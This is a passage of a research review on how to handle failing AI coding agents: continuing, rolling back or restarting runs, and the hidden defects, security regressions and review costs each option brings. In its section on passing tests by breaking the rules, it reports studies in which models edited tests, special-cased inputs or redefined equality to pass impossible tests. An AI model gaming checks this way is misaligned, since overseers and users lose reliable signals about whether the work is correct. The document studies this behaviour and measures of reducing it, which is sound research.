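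On one task, Gemini 3.8 Flash looked through the inherited changes and ran the project's own tests. The tests passed, and it submitted the work without editing any files. Eleven hidden tests still failed, all of which it had passed when it started from scratch. The models could have discarded the inherited changes at any time, but none did on any DeepSWE task.

Models sometimes failed even after noticing the defect. In a sample of 30 failed runs by GPT-6 Sol, the model identified the defect and tried to repair it in 11. Three of the other models did this in at most 2 of 30 runs.

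This is strong evidence for starting again when work looks finished but nobody knows what is wrong with it. It is much weaker evidence about repairing a known fault, because the models had no failed test to work from and no reason to suspect one existed. The cases also exclude every earlier attempt that succeeded, so the drops don't show what happens when an agent inherits good work.

### Why a fuller record can make recovery harder

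Whether it helps to tell the new agent about the failure depends on what the agent learns. *Recovery-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark, starts agents from the environments and action histories of failed Terminal-Bench runs. Models that do well from scratch don't necessarily recover well from these failures. GPT-5 did relatively poorly on fresh tasks but much better at recovery. According to Li and colleagues, the benchmark's results also show that more context from the failed attempt can hurt performance.

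Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) calls the problem "context pollution". The experiments on shorter tasks suggest how it might work. A full history is long and contains earlier mistakes that a model may repeat or build on. It also mixes the agent's observations with its beliefs, and those beliefs were often wrong in failed runs.

In the website example, the message that the folder is not a repository is short, accurate and enough to reveal the mistake. The full history would add about twenty steps of confident work in the wrong folder. An agent that read it all might well accept that the pages were in the right place and look for the fault in the version control settings.

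## Should a failing agent run be continued, rolled back or restarted?

It is usually better to let a struggling agent continue until a test or a clear error shows what went wrong. After that, rolling back to just before the fault and adding a short note about the failure has worked better than continuing from the damaged state or restarting. Restarting from scratch rarely helps if the new run has to share a token budget with the one it replaces.

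### What each option keeps

When the error message appeared at step 23, the agent that had built its website in the wrong folder could continue and move the pages to the right one. It could also go back to step 2 and enter the repository properly, or a new agent could start over in a clean environment. These options differ in what carries over from the failed attempt.

| Option | Conversation | Files | Databases, packages and running programs | Added information |
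|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | All of it | All of them | All of them | None, or advice from a monitor |
| Rollback | Up to the saved point | As saved | Depends on the tool | Often a note about the failure |
| Restart from a machine snapshot | None | As saved | As saved | None |
| Restart with the old edits | None | Original, with the edits available as a patch | Original | The patch |
| Restart with notes | None | Original | Original | Notes on earlier failures |
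| Cold restart | None | Original | Original | None |

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) divide a rollback into three decisions: when to intervene, how far back to go and what to remember. They aim to return to the latest saved point without the cause of the failure, because an earlier point would discard good work and a later one would keep the cause. The agent should remember only what is still true after the rollback. If the website agent returns to step 2, it can usefully remember that its command failed without an error message, but a note that the home page is finished would now be false.

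This method raised average success on three benchmarks by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives. Yu and colleagues also prove that a system free to choose any saved point can do at least as well as one with a restricted choice. But the proof assumes the system makes the best choices, and in practice a model has to choose using an incomplete record.

### Actions that a rollback cannot undo

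Resampling works well for text because a discarded draft has no effect on anything else. But restarting an agent does not recall an email it has already sent. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that removing messages from a prompt does not undo a file write or a request to an outside service.

Software can restore files, and even a database on the agent's own machine, if it saved a copy. A shared database is harder to restore because other people may have changed it since the copy was made, and restoring it would delete their work. Other programs may also have already acted on the wrong entries. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that the rarest kind of rollback was the ability to undo outside effects such as payments and deletions.

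A rollback can even repeat the action, because it removes the agent's record of having done it. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500, crashes, and returns to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The bank recognises repeated requests by reference number, but the model writes a new number the second time, so the bank pays again. In tests with simulated services, all 10 runs that restored a checkpoint repeated the action, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. The paper also reports complaints about 12 agent frameworks, including repeated charges and duplicate emails.

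A cold restart has the same problem, since the new agent doesn't know about the payment either. Zheng and colleagues propose, but had not yet built, a log outside the part of the system that rolls back. If the agent requests a payment that is already in the log, it gets the original receipt and no money moves. Another precaution is to hold outgoing actions until something has checked them, which reduced irreversible mistakes in work cited by *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

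### Can early signs show that a run will fail?

Stopping a bad run early would save a lot of compute, but it requires recognising the run as bad. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, looked for early signs of failure in 147,002 recorded runs of agents fixing software issues. The runs came from two public collections and covered four combinations of model and agent program. Many issues had several runs, so the researchers could compare good and bad attempts at the same issue.

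The main measure was AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen successful run a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. For the combination with the most runs, a predictor based on the issue's text and the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.61 across all issues after 20,000 tokens. Among attempts at the same issue, its AUC was about 0.50. A small language model that the researchers trained to recognise failing attempts also averaged 0.50, on 32,406 attempts.

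So the early signs helped a little in telling hard issues from easy ones, but hardly at all in telling bad attempts from good ones. The agents having barely started doesn't explain this, because in the combination with the most runs, 88% of those still going at 20,000 tokens had already run a test and 33% had edited code.

A high AUC across different issues can be misleading. Attempts at the same issue mostly ended the same way, so a predictor that used only the success rate of other attempts at an issue reached an AUC of 0.97. But it gave every attempt at an issue the same score, so it was useless for deciding which attempt to stop.

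The signs became more predictive only slowly as the runs went on. The AUC within issues was 0.54 after 40,000 tokens and 0.56 after 60,000, when only 23% of the runs were still going. This fits the finding that the first visible sign of trouble in a failed run often appears after the agent can no longer recover.

### Why continuing beat restarting

Srinivasan and colleagues then used the recorded runs to simulate restarts. When a policy stopped a run at 20,000 tokens, they substituted another recorded attempt at the same issue, and the two runs shared one token budget. With a budget of 75,000 tokens, the replacement counted as a success only if it had finished within the remaining 55,000.

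The researchers tested two policies for stopping runs. One stopped the runs with the lowest predicted chance of success, and the other stopped the same share at random. They tried each policy with seven stopping thresholds, four budgets and four combinations of model and agent program, for 224 configurations. In 216 of them, continuing was at least as good as restarting on both success rate and tokens, and strictly better on one. Seven were exact ties. In the remaining configuration, restarting solved an extra 0.003% of attempts but used 376 more tokens on average.

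In one of the four settings, with a limit of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 28.7% of the issues and used an average of 68,100 tokens. Restarting the lowest-scoring half of the runs solved 20.7% and used an average of 69,900. If nothing else distinguishes the current attempt from its replacement, the current one has the advantage of being 20,000 tokens ahead.

The total of 216 makes the case against restarting look somewhat stronger than it is. In half of the configurations, the replacement had at most 30,000 tokens left, and more than nine in ten runs need more than that to finish. But continuing also won in 111 of the 112 configurations with larger budgets. The study counted each message once, although an agent rereads its history at every step. Because a restart begins with a short history, the study may overstate how many tokens it uses compared with continuing. The runs came from open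 models working mostly on Python projects, and monitors with access to a model's internal activity might do better.

### An apparent gain from prediction

In the same setting, stopping the lowest-scoring runs raised the share of issues solved by 1.98 percentage points compared with stopping runs at random. This seems odd if the scores can't identify bad attempts.

Suppose half the issues are easy and half are hard. Continuing a run solves 80% of the easy issues and 10% of the hard ones, while restarting with the remaining budget solves 50% and 5%. Restarting a random half of the runs solves 36.25% of all issues. Restarting only the runs on hard issues solves 42.5%, because runs on easy issues continue. This policy does better than random restarting even though it uses no information about individual attempts, but it does worse than never restarting, which solves 45%.

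Srinivasan and colleagues separate this effect from real skill at picking out bad attempts. For each run, let v be the replacement's chance of success minus the result of continuing (1 for success, 0 for failure). Let D be 1 if the prediction policy stops the run and 0 if not, minus the probability that the random policy stops it. With D̄ and v̄ as the averages for all runs on the same issue,

gain over random stopping = average of D̄v̄ + average of (D − D̄)(v − v̄)

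The first term, the gain from choosing which issues to restart, accounted for 1.75 of the 1.98 points. The second, the gain from choosing among attempts at one issue, accounted for only 0.24 (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). In two of the four settings, using the predictions was worse than stopping at random.

A monitor that can only recognise hard issues would be more useful before the run starts, when its output could be used to choose a different agent or a larger budget. On issues that two of the agent programs both attempted with the same model, one solved 47.3% and the other 33.2%, a much larger difference than any gain from restarting.

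### Restarts with a fresh budget

A restart looks better if the new run gets its own full budget, since the tokens already spent no longer count against it. Wang, Lyu and colleagues tested this in August 2026 in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*. A small monitoring model read the issue and the agent's last eight steps and raised an alarm if failure seemed likely. An alarm led either to a cold restart or to a new run that could use the old edits.

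The new run did not see the old conversation. It could inspect the old run's edits as a patch, apply them or ignore them. Its instructions described the edits as an unverified lead from a stopped attempt. The researchers avoided written summaries because they had noticed that long ones anchored the new run to the old reasoning.

Without intervention, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 66.6% of its 500 runs (five on each of 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified). The monitor stopped about 194 of them at its most aggressive setting. The table shows what happened to those runs, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

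| After an alarm | Failures turned into successes (of 114) | Successes turned into failures (of 80) | Overall success rate | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 0 | 66.6% | 0% |
| Cold restart | 23 | 22 | 66.8% | 18.2% |
| Restart with optional old edits | 33 | 7 | 71.8% | 43.8% |

A fresh budget removed the penalty for restarting, but restarting still had no meaningful advantage over continuing. Of the 194 runs the monitor flagged, 80 would have succeeded if left alone and 81 succeeded when restarted from scratch. This is what one would expect if the alarms identified hard issues rather than bad attempts.

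Offering the old run's edits to the new run brought 25 more successes than a cold restart. Fifteen of these came from runs that the monitor should not have stopped, because the new run could pick up the good work. The edits had to be complete, so the system let the old run continue after an alarm until its edits had settled. Stopping it immediately raised the share of good runs lost from 8.8% to 18.8%. Letting the old run continue is one reason the method used more tokens.

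Agents in *SWE-Residual* did much worse when they inherited another agent's files. One likely reason for the difference is that those files were already in place, with no warning that they came from a failed attempt, while here the edits were off by default and the agent knew they might be wrong.

### Correcting a run without stopping it

The least disruptive intervention is to send the agent advice while it works. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Meta. At regular intervals, a second model checks whether the agent is ignoring the user's instructions, going in circles or repeatedly misusing tools. If it finds one of these problems, it adds a correction to the agent's conversation. About 29% of the 42,807 runs in an earlier sample had at least one of them.

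Agents recovered in 90.9% of the runs with one correction and 79.1% of the runs with several. A run counted as recovered if a judging model saw progress and no repeat of the problem in the next 15 steps, whether or not the agent completed the task. Some agents would have recovered without help, and the researchers noticed cases in which the advice arrived after the agent had already recovered.

A 15-day trial with half of the users' traffic gives a better idea of the benefit. The system reduced tokens per session by 5.3% and how often engineers had to step in by 4.2%. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. These savings are useful for a company with thousands of developers, but far smaller than you might expect from a 90% recovery rate. When agents didn't recover, the most common reason was that they ignored the advice.

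Advice can also disrupt an agent that is doing well. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier system in which Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed the agent's steps and suggested corrections. The reviews raised the smaller Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 48.2% to 52.4%, but lowered Qwen3.6-27B's from 66.6% to 63.4%. The agents in SELF-POT also completed fewer app workflows when they had to review their work after every two steps.

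*PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) intervenes only once, when the agent first tries to edit the project's source code. By then the agent has usually explored the project and tried to reproduce the bug. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads this work and writes a repair plan, which is added to the agent's conversation before it continues. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the success rate of an agent running Qwen3-Coder-30B from 50.2% to 65.0%. Regular reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 67.6%, though the difference between the two methods could be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $232 in total for the regular reviews and $26 for the single plans.

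### Resuming or restarting with the same plan

The same method can rescue runs that have already failed. Patel and colleagues restored each of 223 failed runs by the Qwen3-Coder agent to the last reasoning step before the agent's first edit, then resumed it. The table shows how many succeeded.

| Added when the run resumed | Failures fixed, of 223 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 |
| A request to reconsider its reasoning | 13 |
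| A plan from the agent's own model | 12 |
| A plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 |
| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 |

When a new agent started from the original files with the same GPT-5.6 Sol plans, it fixed 81 failures, so the quality of the plan mattered far more than whether the run was resumed or restarted. The restarted runs made twice as many model calls but used only 22% more tokens, because each call in a resumed run includes a longer history.

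A resumed run also got only the steps that the original had left, while a restarted run got the full number. With equal step budgets, resuming might have beaten restarting. The savings calculation leaves out the original run, which is reasonable only if that run has already happened.

Where the run resumed mattered less. The researchers could restore 161 failed runs at four different points. Resuming from the chosen point fixed 56 of them, compared with 43 from a point after 20% of the actions and 50 from a point after 90%. None of the differences in the paired comparisons was statistically significant.

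Resuming can also break a run that would have succeeded. Of 178 runs that had originally solved their issue, 10 failed when resumed without a plan, 10 when resumed with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, and 26 when resumed with plans from a weaker model. With the weaker model's plans, the success rate over all 500 issues was lower than the agent had achieved alone.

### Rolling back files and conversation together

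*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to go back. It saves the conversation and the working folder before each model call. A stuck agent can choose one of these saved points, write itself a note about what went wrong, and continue from there with the note.

To test it, they built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. After each submission, the agent learns the first requirement it has not met. A run ends when the agent meets every requirement or fails the same one five times in a row. The researchers compared rollback against continuing from the current state and against restarting from the original files with notes on earlier failures. They also ran the three strategies on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

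| Strategy | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Restart with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Rollback with a note | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

One task shows how rollback can work better than continuing or restarting. The agent had to repair an astronomy library and catalogue its image files without changing six deliberately broken test files. In the run that continued, the agent used a wrong setting, and the catalogue program overwrote the broken files with valid ones. The agent made new broken files but could not reproduce the original contents. Restarting restored the originals but discarded the repairs to the library, and none of the 26 restarts met every requirement. In the rollback run, the agent made the same mistake, then rolled back to just before it ran the catalogue program. This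 kept the repairs, restored the test files and let the agent try again with a note about the setting. It then met all ten requirements.

All three parts of the method were necessary. With GPT-5.4, success fell from 87.8% to 65.9% when the system restored the files but kept the whole conversation, and to 51.2% when it left out the note. Restoring the conversation but not the files reduced success to 43.9%, which is lower than with no rollback at all. The conversation then describes an earlier version of the files than the one the agent is working on. Rewinding only the chat in a coding tool creates the same mismatch.

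The results probably overstate the benefit of rollback. The researchers built MettleBench around ordinary operations that are hard to reverse, the agent received accurate feedback after every submission, and there was no limit on tokens. On Terminal-Bench, rollback solved only four more of the 89 tasks than continuing did. With GPT-5.4 mini, rollback's lead over restarting in the number of tasks solved was not statistically significant. The system restores only the working folder, so it does not undo network requests or reset outside services and running programs.

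### Saving the whole machine

A full snapshot also saves databases, installed packages and running programs. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) expected returning to promising snapshots to beat starting again, but found the opposite. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on five Terminal-Bench tasks, five times each, with a budget of a million tokens for each of the 25 cases. Three fresh tries within that budget solved 17 cases. An initial run, followed by up to two new agents that started from its snapshots, solved 6. Graviet works at Daytona, whose sandbox software made the snapshots, so the result went against the company's interest.

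The new agents often ran out of tokens because the first run had already used part of the budget. They inherited the machine but not the conversation, so they had to work out what the previous agent had been doing. One used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000. Some snapshots contained a plausible but wrong solution, which the new agent kept editing. The system chose snapshots by signs of activity, such as file edits and test runs, which don't show whether the work is good.

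Snapshots did help on a task that the researchers designed around a database outside the code repository. Agents that started from a snapshot solved it in 4 of 5 attempts, while agents that started with only the saved code changes, or with nothing, never solved it. In the one failed attempt with a snapshot, the agent had the database it needed but did not notice that one update to it was still missing.

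### Why the studies favour different options

Both studies used a shared budget, but fresh attempts did worse than continuing in the recorded runs and better than using snapshots in the Daytona experiment. In both, the better strategy gave each attempt enough tokens to finish, which the fresh attempts had in the Daytona experiment, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues interrupted runs that were still making progress. A shared budget is therefore a reason to avoid stopping a run halfway, but not to avoid trying again after it has clearly failed.

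The evidence of failure needed to justify a restart depends on how often restarting rescues a bad run and how often it ruins a good one. With the rates from Wang and colleagues, an alarm has to be right more than 58% of the time for a cold restart to help, and theirs was right 59% of the time. When the new run could use the old edits, the threshold fell to 23%, so it is important to keep the old work available when failure is only predicted. If a reliable test has already failed, there is no success to lose, and the choice depends on which option most often fixes the fault for its cost.

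The most useful part of the conversation is what came before the mistake. Patel and colleagues could reuse it efficiently because they resumed before the agent had edited any source code. The agents that started from snapshots wasted tokens because they had no conversation to draw on. In the AgentRewind experiment, keeping the conversation from after the mistake did harm. If nobody can locate the mistake, there is no good point to return to, so a reasonable alternative is a fresh run with the old edits supplied as an optional patch.

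## Which strategy leaves more hidden defects?

Neither strategy clearly leaves fewer hidden defects. On short programs, choosing among several new attempts has done at least as well as repeated revision at the same budget. In an existing project, regeneration can discard behaviour that already works, while repair can preserve an unnoticed fault. Later changes are most likely to fail when they build on code that already fails tests the agent hasn't seen.

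### How a fault gets past the tests

Suppose the median function has become part of a larger program. A new version with any of these faults could still pass all three original tests.

| Strategy | Hidden fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Satisfies only the visible test | The function returns 2.5 whenever the input is [4, 1, 3, 2] |
| Repair | Breaks behaviour that no test covers | The new code sorts the caller's own list instead of a copy |
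| Repair | Leaves related parts inconsistent | A function that calculates quartiles still uses the old rule |
| Regeneration | Loses an earlier fix | The new version lacks a check for empty lists that someone had added |
| Regeneration | Changes behaviour that users rely on | The function returns 3.0 instead of 3, which another program can't read |
| Regeneration | Repeats a shared misunderstanding | Every new version counts missing values as zero |

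A test with another even-length list would expose the special case in the first row. The lost check and the changed number format are easier to find by comparing the outputs of the old and new versions on the same inputs.

### Passing a test by breaking the rules

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models pass tests by violating their instructions in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests in two sets of programming tasks to contradict the written specification. In one task, the correct count was 2 but the altered test expected 3. The prompt told models to stop and report flawed tests, so any pass counted as cheating.

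GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks from real software projects when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short competition problems with one wrong value, it cheated on only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised the test's input, gave different answers on successive calls, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

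The rates for real projects are approximate because some of the altered test files didn't work. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of the 348 tasks with one wrong value and 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests for this reason.

Repair loops make cheating somewhat more common. When models could resubmit after seeing which tests had failed, their average success on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but cheating on the contradictory tests rose from 33% to 38%. Most of the cheating therefore happened without repeated feedback, so regeneration has much the same risk if the model can see the tests. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, though it also lowered performance on the original tasks. Blind resampling can keep the tests hidden from the model and use them only to accept or reject each output.

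Giving the model an acceptable way to stop also helps. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%. The option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. A forum post, *aleval do language models lie about reward hacking*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 92.2% of the impossible competition problems and GPT-5.4 passed 80.6%, compared with 3.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini and GPT-5.4 always admitted what they had done, which the post interprets as a sign that they were confused about the task. But *CheatBench* (2026), which also covers mathematical research and office work, found that cheating was still common among frontier models.

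A program can also pass its tests legitimately and still be wrong. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, while hidden tests combined features that the specification already required. For example, a database might join tables and group rows correctly in separate queries but fail when one query does both.

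The researchers compared a single chain of repairs, a chain that keeps its best version, and a branching search that can also start new drafts. With each method, Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests but scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. Codex got its best hidden-test score with branching, but OpenCode had its largest gap between visible and hidden scores. Starting new drafts therefore didn't reliably prevent hidden defects, and neither did longer searches.

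### Security flaws introduced by revision

*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) started with ten C and Java programs in which experts and automated tools had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each program ten times under each of four kinds of request, each time working from the previous version.

| Request | Distinct vulnerabilities | Of which critical |
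|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Improve speed or memory use | 124 | 37 |
| Make the code better | 67 | 14 |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |

The model introduced flaws even when asked to improve security, partly because it replaced standard encryption functions with its own. Programs had an average of 2.1 vulnerabilities after the first revisions and 6.2 in the last three rounds. The paper's main result is a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. Since the original programs had no known vulnerabilities, that increase must be measured from an early revision.

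The study gives reason for caution about unsupervised revision, but it can't show that regeneration is safer, because GPT-4o never rewrote the programs from scratch. Many of the requests were also not repairs, and a program that gains features has more code in which flaws can occur.

Revision did better with feedback from a security checker. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) covers 5,968 runs in which Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large wrote cloud configurations and then repaired them up to five times. The share of security checks passed rose from 73% to 83.4% after four repairs, then fell slightly to 82.6% after the fifth.

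In 13.8% of runs, a check that had passed failed after a later repair. The figure falls to 3.3% if it includes only checks that went from passing for every part of the configuration to failing for every part. The true rate probably lies between the two, because the higher figure includes measurement errors and the lower one leaves out real losses, such as when one of two storage areas loses its encryption.

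Repairs that made a previously passing check fail changed 2.6 times as much code as those that didn't. This suggests that large rewrites, whether in repair or regeneration, put existing safeguards at risk. But some faults may need a large rewrite because they are difficult, and that difficulty would itself make such a failure more likely.

Revising code can add vulnerabilities, even with an automated security gate. Agyekum and Santos cite a study in which 43.7% of GPT-4o's revision chains contained more vulnerabilities than the original code. Adding the gate increased hidden degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%.

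### Corrections that need to spread

A correction in one place often requires changes elsewhere. Moving a flight to the next day, for example, may also mean changing the hotel booking and the airport transfer. In *What Else Needs Fixing?*, Kikuta (2026) tested how well models handle such changes, using 120 structured documents, including itineraries, invoices and project schedules. Each came with the conversation in which a user and a model had built it. The user then asked for one change, and the model had to make every necessary edit and no others.

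Six models made all the right edits on the first try in 68.3% to 93.0% of cases. Most errors were missed edits. The conversation helped because it explained how parts of the document depended on each other. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 81.7% of cases with only the document and in 90.3% with both the document and the conversation.

In Kikuta's tests with five model calls, generating several versions of the edits and having the model choose one improved results by 3.3% to 12.5%. Having the model repeatedly review its edits improved results by 0.5% to 8.2%. Choosing among versions generally still did better when Kikuta matched the costs. This supports making several independent attempts at a repair, but it provides little evidence about regenerating the whole document, because every method only edited the original.

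### Inherited failures and untidy code

Agents tend to make their own programs messier as they extend them. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 36 problems with 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent received new requirements and had to extend its earlier program without seeing the tests.

The researchers measured a form of untidiness they call structural erosion. They scored each function by multiplying the number of independent paths through it by the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total score that comes from functions with more than ten paths. It rose in 77% of the agents' runs and averaged 0.68, compared with 0.34 in 473 Python projects on GitHub.

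Tidier code didn't fail less often. A prompt that warned against needless complexity cut erosion in GPT-5.5's programs from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which its program passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

Earlier requirements were a bigger obstacle. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5's program passed all the tests for the current stage in 28.1% of stages, but it passed both the current and earlier tests in only 14.8%. So nearly half of the programs that passed all the current tests failed an earlier one. Some had broken behaviour that used to work, while others had never got that behaviour right.

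*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the two explanations more directly with a benchmark called SWE-Maintain. Agents made three changes in a row to real Python projects. They attempted each later change twice, once starting from code with the developers' earlier changes and once from code with their own. The task and hidden tests were the same both times.

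Across 1,996 such pairs, agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when all the earlier tests also had to pass. The table divides the pairs by the state of the agent's code before the new task.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | All tests pass at the end, from developers' code | All tests pass at the end, from agent's code | Effect of agent's code on solving the new task |
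|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

When the agent's code passed all earlier tests, neither difference was distinguishable from zero. When it failed any of them, agents almost never repaired the old failures and also did worse on the new task.

One agent had to add a function that reads a description of code changes from text. Its version split the text into lines and lost the line endings, so it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let another part of the program accept text too. The agent copied its faulty method and failed again, but it solved that task when it started from the developers' version.

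The 1.9% figure overstates the harm, because an inherited failure counts against the agent even though nobody told it about the failure. The 7.6-point loss on the new task doesn't have this problem. Some of the inherited failures were missing work rather than broken code, since in 28% of these cases the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task. But agents still lost 4.4 points on the new task when the inherited code ran but gave wrong results. The conclusion that inherited failures matter more than untidiness is therefore well supported, at least for small changes, as the developers' own changes had a median length of 17 lines.

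Code that passes the earlier tests can still have hidden defects. In another project, an agent updated code for Python 3 only where its task required it, while the developers had updated the whole file with one change. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one, but 8 of 10 tests for the third task failed on the agent's version because later code relied on the wider change.

### What changes when a model rewrites working code

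*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found a disadvantage for agent-written code even when it had passed its tests. The study's method, CodeThread, removes the contents of working functions and has an agent rewrite them from a description. The researchers kept only rewrites that passed all the existing tests. An agent then tried to fix a real issue in the project, starting from either the rewritten or the original functions.

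Although the study was about maintenance, it is also a good test of regenerating part of a project. Agents did worse with the rewritten functions than with the originals in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. In the 454 cases where agents succeeded with only one version, that version was the original 64.3% of the time.

Changes in how the rewritten code checked its inputs or handled errors predicted these failures, but standard measures of its complexity did not. For example, a rewritten function might return an empty value where the original raised an error. Among the cases where only one version led to success, such changes multiplied the odds that the successful version was the original by 1.83. But Patel and colleagues could link only about a fifth of the failures they examined to such a change.

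CodeThread and SWE-Maintain may reach different results because they give agents different tasks. In SWE-Maintain, agents add small pieces of behaviour that the instructions describe. In CodeThread, they replace established code, which may contain many undocumented decisions. The models may also have seen the original code during training, but this is also possible in SWE-Maintain, which found no disadvantage once the earlier tests passed.

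Regenerating code can remove behaviours that users rely on but that appear in neither the request nor the tests. Suppose there are ten such behaviours and the new version preserves each with probability 0.95. If these chances are independent, all ten survive with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. A small repair will usually preserve more of them because it leaves most of the code unchanged.

CodeThread compares agents' functions with human ones. It doesn't compare rewriting with repair, or two versions by the same agent, so it can't separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of having an agent write the code.

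### Faults that every attempt shares

Generating more versions can protect against a hidden fault only if some of them lack it. Suppose 20% of outputs have a certain fault. If each output independently has that same risk, the chance that all five in a set have the fault is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%.

Now suppose the fault comes mainly from ambiguous requests. On a fifth of tasks, each output has the fault with probability 0.9, and on the rest with probability 0.025. The average is still 20%, but all five outputs have the fault on 11.8% of tasks, nearly 370 times as often as if the faults were independent. Five matching outputs may therefore reflect one ambiguous request, and clarifying it is more likely to help than a sixth attempt.

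Models repeat some mistakes but not all of them. Some majority votes stay wrong over thousands of attempts. But when Kikuta kept only the edits that all five versions shared, the success rate fell by 13.2% to 21.3%, because some versions included necessary edits that others had missed. Keeping every edit from any version recovered many of the missed edits but added unnecessary changes.

### A comparison at equal budget

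*Beyond Passing Tests* offers the closest comparison of the two strategies. It tested ways of improving code using up to four, eight or sixteen model calls. Its version of best-of-n, which ranked programs partly by the number of warnings from a code analyser, matched or beat self-refinement, a reviewing agent and several other methods in 13 to 16 of 16 comparisons on complexity, security and judged quality. The ranking did not use any of those three measures directly.

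A loop that repaired the analyser's warnings removed more of them than best-of-n did. But a judging model rated the loop's code lower for every model tested. On one benchmark, the loop lowered the hidden-test score by up to 9.94 points, even though it also checked its programs against public tests. This drop may be specific to that benchmark, which models have probably seen in training, because no method measurably changed correctness on newer contest problems.

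Best-of-n also left hidden defects. With both Gemma models tested, its programs passed fewer hidden tests as it drew more samples.

These results favour regeneration for new, self-contained programs, which have no earlier fixes to lose. None of the studies here takes the same failed outputs from an existing project, spends an equal budget on repairing and regenerating them, and counts the hidden defects in the versions that pass. An experiment to do this could work as follows:

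1. Collect failed changes to real projects, including some with earlier fixes that a new version could undo.
2. For each failure, run self-repair, blind resampling and regeneration with a short note about the fault. Give each the same budget, counting both the text the model reads and the text it writes.
3. Accept the first version from each strategy that passes the same visible tests.
4. Check the accepted versions with hidden tests for the new request, tests for earlier requests, and a security review. Run the old and new versions on recorded inputs to find changes in behaviour.
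5. Have an agent make the same later change to every accepted version, and measure how often it succeeds.

People should write or check the hidden tests. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), the best test suites that agents wrote from specifications scored 55.5% on the benchmark's main measure of strength.

The results should include the number of hidden defects per accepted output and per original task. If repair gets more of the hard tasks past the visible tests, its accepted outputs may contain more defects because the tasks were harder. Comparing only the tasks on which both strategies produced an accepted version would help separate the effect of the strategy from that of task difficulty. Running each strategy several times on each task would also show how often its outputs share a fault.

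The experiment would have to be fairly large. If the true rates of hidden defects were a and b, the number of accepted outputs needed from each strategy would be about

7.84 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hidden defect rates of 10% and 15% at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 680 accepted outputs per strategy. Using the same tasks for each strategy could reduce that number.

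## What does each strategy cost the people who check the work?

A small repair usually takes less time to check than a new version, because the reviewer has already read the rest. Good automatic tests remove much of this advantage, and a repair that affects many other parts of a program can take longer to check than a new version.

### A simple model of review time

Suppose a person reviews one attempt after another and accepts each with probability a. They review 1/a attempts on average before they accept one. If each review takes r minutes and they spend w minutes writing a prompt or patch, the expected total is

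human time = r/a + w

If the person writes something new for every attempt, the total is (r + w)/a. Either way, the total includes only the time until they accept a version, which may still have defects they missed.

In an invented example, a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each full draft and accepts 60% of them. The reviewer spends 4 minutes on each small patch to a draft they have already read, and accepts 50% of those. The expected review time per accepted result is 20/0.6, or about 33 minutes, for new drafts and 4/0.5, or 8 minutes, for patches. If the reviewer also writes every patch by hand, patching is still faster as long as each patch takes less than about 12.7 minutes to diagnose and write.

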